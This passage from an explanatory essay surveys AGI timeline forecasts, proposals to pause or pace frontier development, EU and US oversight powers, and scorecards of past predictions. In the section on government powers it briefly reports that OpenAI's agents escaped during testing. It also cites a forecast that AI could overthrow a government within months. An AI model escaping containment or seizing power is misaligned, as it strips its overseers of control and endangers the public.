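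Nobody can estimate the delay from this proposal yet. A limit would hold a lab back for as long as its safeguards lagged behind its models, and Altman and Brockman haven't said where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also haven't said who would check the limit or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

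### Pausing algorithms, or pacing everything

Paul Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he thinks labs should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence while the labs were still building it, and the labs would then find it too risky to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

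Cotra's formula for the pace of progress gives a rough idea of how much such a pause would delay AGI. If algorithms normally account for half to two-thirds of progress, freezing them would leave between a third and half of the old pace. Anthropic now moves at about twice the old pace, so a one-year pause would lose roughly one and a half years of old-pace progress, or slightly more. Labs that then resumed at today's doubled pace would need nine or ten months to make that up, so each year of Christiano's pause might delay AGI by that long, assuming every leading developer joined. The pause's length would depend on how quickly labs could secure themselves, and there is no good estimate of that.

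Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. By September 2026 he believed that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He hopes for this delay but does not forecast it. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a proposal for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

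### What governments can stop

The European Union has the stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month.

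These powers have probably not delayed AGI so far. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but a lab in California can go on developing it. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers the kind of testing in which OpenAI's agents escaped. The fine is only a modest deterrent, because at the growth rate Todd calculated for 2025, the leading AI companies' combined revenue rises by 3% in about a week. Losing European customers would cost them much more.

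At the federal level, the United States relies mainly on voluntary promises. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These commitments follow the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September.

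Audits take staff time but don't require anyone to stop training, so their direct effect on the date is likely to be small. They could matter more later, because competitors won't keep to a speed limit unless they can see that the others are keeping to it. Amodei considers evaluators with employee-like access the key to checking this. If Congress passed a law like the one he proposes, the delay would depend on where it set the limits.

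### "If we do not slow"

Many of the shortest forecasts leave out all such delays. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year "if we do not slow". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) similarly writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, his summary of the interview, that AI could plausibly overthrow a government within 6 to 12 months unless people act very quickly to prevent it.

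To turn a conditional forecast into a plain prediction, one has to add the chance of a slowdown:

P(by 2027) = P(no slowdown) × P(by 2027 if none) + P(slowdown) × P(by 2027 despite one)

Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and a 10% chance with one. The overall probability is 50% if the chance of a slowdown is 20%, and 40% if that chance is 40%. A reader who agrees with the forecaster about the technology but thinks a slowdown is more likely could therefore conclude that it probably won't arrive by then.

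Conditional forecasts are also harder to score afterwards. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, forecasters who predicted one may be able to blame a slowdown, and people will argue about whether it was "substantial". A twenty-five-day slowdown at one company surely wasn't substantial, but a year of agreed limits would be. Some forecasters also hope to bring about the slowdown that their forecasts assume won't happen. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so the date they give will be wrong if their warning works.

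Unlike forecasts that assume no slowdown, Karpathy's ten-year estimate seems to allow time for safety and societal work, which he counted as part of what remained. Comparing the dates directly therefore overstates how much the forecasters disagree about the technology.

### Racing rivals

It is doubtful that anyone will slow down much. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that labs need shared rules so that the careful ones don't fall behind. Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with his staff that month, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that rivals might be hard to persuade. Amodei adds that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.

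Critics also distrust the people who would set the pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. A common speed limit could help the leading company by making it harder for others to catch up. That is a good reason to want somebody else to set the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is a bad idea.

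Competition from China limits how much American companies can delay AGI by themselves. If they are nine months ahead and stop for two years, Chinese developers will reach the same point after nine months and can continue from there. The pause might delay AGI by somewhat more than nine months, since Chinese developers would have fewer American advances to copy, but probably not by the full two years. If China can steal the training methods, as Lifland and colleagues think it probably could, the lead would allow much less delay. Security work therefore slows research now but would make a longer pause possible later, which is the main reason Christiano wants to do it first.

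Competition also gives companies a reason to do some safety work quickly. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback while he led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend. The method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, and sold far more AI as a result. A reliable defence against prompt injection could likewise increase sales of agents, because companies could then give them access that is now too risky.

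## How have the estimates moved, and whose have held up?

In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". That is nearly Karpathy's definition of AGI, and no machine met it by 1985. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell, his partner on one of the first AI programs, had predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Both took nearly forty years. A program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

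In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who both worked on AI risk, collected 95 predictions of human-level AI to test the old joke that it is always twenty years away. The joke exaggerates, but the predictions did cluster around that figure, with more than a third placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs and like those that had already failed.

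A forecast of 15 to 25 years is near enough to be interesting but far enough off that few people will check it later. Karpathy's ten years is shorter, but the study suggests that expertise alone doesn't make a forecast very reliable.

The failure of every past prediction is weaker evidence than it sounds, because until AGI arrives, we can only check predictions whose date has passed, and those are all wrong by definition. Someone who said in 1965 that it would take until 2030 may still be right. It is more useful to track how the predicted wait changes. If a forecaster says "ten years" in 2025 and again in 2030, the date has slipped by five years, and the estimate was never really tied to a date. If the forecaster keeps the same date, the wait shrinks by a year every year. If progress keeps beating expectations, the date moves earlier.

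### Dates from the same people, years apart

Most people and groups with a long record of estimates have moved their dates closer. The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 are easy to compare because the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked researchers who had published at the same two conferences almost identical questions. The estimated date barely changed between the two surveys, although GPT-3 came out in that period, and then moved much closer after ChatGPT's release.

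AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives medians going back to 2018 for Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027*. They use AGI to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Some of the early figures are reconstructions, such as Kokotajlo's 2070, which is a guess based on a 30% chance by 2040 that he entered on Metaculus. The figures for April 2026 apply the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported then. The early Metaculus figures come from 80,000 Hours in 2025. Cotra's figures are for "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

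| Who | When | Even odds by | Wait at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| | 2022 | 2060 | 38 years |
| | Autumn 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| Metaculus, stricter question | 2020 | About 2070 | 50 years |
| | December 2024 | 2031 | 6 years |
| | October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 years |
| | August 2022 | 2040 | 18 years |
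| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2018 | About 2070 | 52 years |
| | November 2020 | 2030 | 10 years |
| | December 2022 | 2027 | 5 years |
| | April 2025 | 2028 | 3 years |
| | January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 years |
| | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3 years |
| Eli Lifland | 2021 | 2060 | 39 years |
| | July 2022 | 2050 | 28 years |
| | January 2024 | 2038 | 14 years |
| | April 2025 | 2031 | 6 years |
| | January 2026 | January 2035 | 9 years |
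| | April 2026 | About mid-2033 | 7 years |

In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave a ten-year estimate, though for a "point of no return" rather than for AGI itself. In the six years since, his date has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030, rather than slipping to 2036 as it would have if he had kept saying ten years.

Sceptics have shortened their estimates too. In a written debate in November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil estimated when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo said four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40, which meant 2063. Erdil's median is now 2040 for full automation, a harder milestone.

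In 2025, contrary to the general trend, the estimates from Metaculus, Kokotajlo and Lifland all moved to later dates, Lifland's by four years between April and November. AI Futures Project attributes his change to corrections to its own model and to "downlift", METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. Lifland helped write AI 2027, the best-known fast scenario, but by November, a month after Karpathy's interview, his median for AGI was 2035, the same date as Karpathy's.

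Then the estimates started moving earlier. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029. He moved it to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and his colleagues all thought one was likely to arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

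A little of the August change may come from a change in definition. Lifland and colleagues decided that month to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. They admitted that they hadn't been clear about this before, and that some of them had been assuming the opposite.

Is it a bad sign when a forecaster keeps moving in one direction? A good forecaster can't expect to be more confident tomorrow than today, because anyone who expects that should be more confident already. It follows that if someone's probabilities are well calibrated, the chance that a probability of *p*₀ will ever climb to *p*₁ is at most

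*p*₀ / *p*₁

In 2021 Lifland roughly shared a view that gave transformative AI a little over 10% by 2036. By January 2026 he gave AGI 50% by 2035. If the two milestones are close enough to compare, a well-calibrated forecaster would raise an estimate that much only about one time in five. He may have been unlucky, but more likely his starting figure was too low. He says he was deliberately discounting short timelines then because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them. The other forecasters in the table don't independently confirm this, since the same few models surprised everyone.

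### Did Kokotajlo push AGI back to 2034?

In October 2026, Voss reported in Auton AI News that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. Both years are wrong. His median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and it was December 2030 in January. The article's headline was also about AGI being pushed back to 2034, but further down Voss gives that year for superintelligence, a later milestone, and puts autonomous coding in the early 2030s.

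AI Futures Project had already complained that the Guardian, the Independent and other papers had made similar mistakes. Its website used to show its model's forecast with Lifland's inputs by default. Reporters mistook this for Kokotajlo's opinion, which is probably where 2034 came from.

The papers had also compared a mode with a median. The mode is the most likely year, and it falls before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 25% in 2027, 20% in 2028, and 45% spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until late 2028. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) sets its scenario in the modal year. Scott Alexander, a co-author, told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which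 means the team saw an 80% chance that reality would be slower.

| Date | Whose it was | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The *AI 2027* authors, April 2025 | The single most likely year for AGI |
| 2028 | Kokotajlo, April 2025 | Median for AGI |
| Late 2029 | Kokotajlo, January 2026 | Median for an Automated Coder |
| December 2030 | Kokotajlo, January 2026 | Median for AGI (TED-AI) |
| About 2034 | Probably the model with Lifland's inputs | Superintelligence |
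| January 2035 | Lifland, January 2026 | Median for AGI (TED-AI) |

So Kokotajlo's estimate actually moved about two and a half years later, which is still a substantial change. By the time Voss's article appeared, he had reversed most or all of it.

### Todd's scorecard

Nobody can check AGI forecasts against the outcome yet, but the people who make them also make shorter-term forecasts. In October 2026 Todd checked 18 months of these, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders had mostly overestimated it slightly, so he suggests treating their forecast of six months as six to 18 months.

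| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
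| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| Effects on jobs and GDP | Most forecasters: small so far | Small so far |

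Todd was more bullish than most of the panel on both benchmarks, but he still predicted much slower progress than occurred. His forecast of six hours for the time horizon was closer. He may have been too high only on revenue, where his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of this year. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning the latest month's revenue times twelve.

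He gives two reasons for his misses. Early in 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated every point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain. Scores tend to follow an S-curve, where the odds of a right answer grow by a roughly constant factor in a given time. Doubling the odds takes a score from 2% to 4%, from 10% to 18%, or from 40% to 57%, so a two-point gain at the bottom of the scale reflects as much progress as a 17-point gain in the middle. Going from 40% to 94% takes about four and a half doublings, and AI did that in nine months.

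Forecasters did better on other scorecards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts of several benchmark scores at the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents underestimated progress on computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and on a hacking test called Cybench (62% against 82%), but overestimated it on the programming test SWE-bench Verified (88% against 81%).

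Even the very accurate FrontierMath forecast benefited from the survey's timing. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, OpenAI announced a 24% score for its o3 model while the survey was open. That score was already higher than the median earlier respondents had predicted for the end of 2025, a year later.

Over a longer period the record is better still. The 2016 survey asked researchers about 32 specific milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which reviewed their forecasts after ChatGPT, judged them "just right" overall. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that people in an earlier forecasting tournament underestimated benchmark performance but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Experts therefore don't always underestimate AI progress, though they did underestimate what models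 could do in 2025 and 2026, most of all in mathematics.

### Twenty-eight years early

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, more than 29 years away. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, with a computer-checked proof.

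The LEAP panel was less far off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve it, by 2040. The experts' figure for 2027 was only 10%, and Todd's, which he calls "woefully off", was 7%.

We can measure these misses in bits of surprise, which are −log₂ *p* for a forecaster who gave probability *p* to something that then happened. The LEAP expert scores 3.3 bits and Todd 3.8, compared with one bit for someone who had said 50%. Neither miss is especially bad for a single question, since a calibrated forecaster should see 10% events happen one time in ten. The researchers' median of 2054 looks much worse, but a median alone doesn't show how much probability they gave to an early result.

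Todd says he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea, but there turned out to be hardly any. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict this. Gary Marcus dismissed his July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

Sceptics also make forecasts, but Todd's ranking has no separate category for them. Marcus's remark is one example. Another, according to Voss, came from Tim Dettmers, a researcher on efficient AI hardware, who predicted in December 2025 that progress would stall by 2027. He argued that each new generation of chips brings smaller gains while using more power. He may still be right about the chips, but AI progress has sped up since he wrote.

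### The authors of *AI 2027* mark their own work

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it contains many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared each one with what had happened and concluded that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A note from July raised this estimate to 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures one includes and how one averages them.

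The February average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The scenario predicted that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Growth in METR's time horizon was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on whether we compare it with the scenario's published graph, which contained an error, or with the model the graph was meant to show.

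To turn a pace into a date, one stretches the time between the scenario's publication in April 2025 and the predicted event:

months from April 2025 = months predicted / pace

In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, 33 months after publication.

| Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
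|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

In February the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and so preferred somewhat later dates, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace is better than it sounds, because its authors thought the scenario was on the fast side. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028. If that means mid-2028, and the scenario's date is mid-2027, he expected about 70% of the scenario's pace. Progress so far has matched or beaten that, which makes his later move to the end of 2030 look like an overreaction to a slow year.

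One reason to give the authors somewhat less credit is that they graded their own predictions. Another is that in August they dropped the oldest predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. SWE-bench Verified had been one of their worst results, so removing it would have raised the average even if nothing else had changed.

Second Thoughts makes a more serious objection. On the authors' own estimate at the time, AI was giving software research only 17% of the speed-up they had predicted, and the 65% came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The second half of the scenario depends on that speed-up, so it was the worst number to get wrong. One of the authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue does show that customers find the models useful, but METR's November report answers the objection more directly, because it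 implies a speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario.

Most of the written description of 2025 also held up, including its account of agents as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. Lifland and colleagues concede that China hasn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, and that the leading American companies aren't as secure as the scenario predicted. They were most wrong about how much the public would care about AI, though they suspect the survey they chose was a poor measure of it.

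### From a score to a date

Forecasters expected progress in mathematics and programming to come later than it did. They may be making the same mistake about AGI, but how far to bring their dates forward depends on which past error one expects them to repeat. LEAP's experts said in spring 2026 that AGI was about 24 years away. The table shortens that wait by the size of each of three past errors in turn.

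| Error | Size | LEAP's 2050 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on a major mathematical problem | Wait 17 times too long | Late 2027 |
| Todd on nearly solving FrontierMath | Wait about 4 times too long | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's respondents on FrontierMath in 2025 | About right | 2050 |

We can also apply Todd's correction to the leaders' forecasts. In January 2026 Amodei said that powerful AI could be one or two years away, and the correction widens this to between January 2027 and January 2032.

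There are also fewer independent results here than the length of the tables suggests. Todd's review covers five formal forecasts of his own, and nearly all of them depend on one thing, the speed of AI progress in 2025 and 2026. If *n* forecasts have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.7, that is 1.3.

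The choice of questions matters as much. Todd wrote his review a month after the Navier–Stokes result, when mathematics was an obvious topic to include. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) instead tracks the most prominent public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses include Hinton on radiologists, Amodei on 90% of code, Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman on agents joining the workforce that year. Both records are accurate, but the ledger alone would make AI look wildly overhyped because it collects bold claims, which tend to fail. Todd mostly looked at a panel's answers to questions it was given.

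The surprises were concentrated in work that a computer can check. Redwood Research's post on very large programming jobs put AI's time horizon on easily verified tasks at about 20 times its horizon on METR's tasks, compared with an earlier expectation of about four times. That is a reason to expect progress in mathematics and coding to keep running ahead of forecasts, but it is weak evidence about how soon AI could do the work of a nurse or a manager.

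The cautious majority was right about jobs and GDP, the quantities closest to an economic definition of AGI. This was an easy forecast, since "no large change yet" is correct every year until a large change happens. Still, anyone who had applied the lesson of FrontierMath to the whole economy would have been wrong.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. In November, the best models reached about a working week on METR's new, harder set of tasks, close to the top of her January range and less than half of her March guess.
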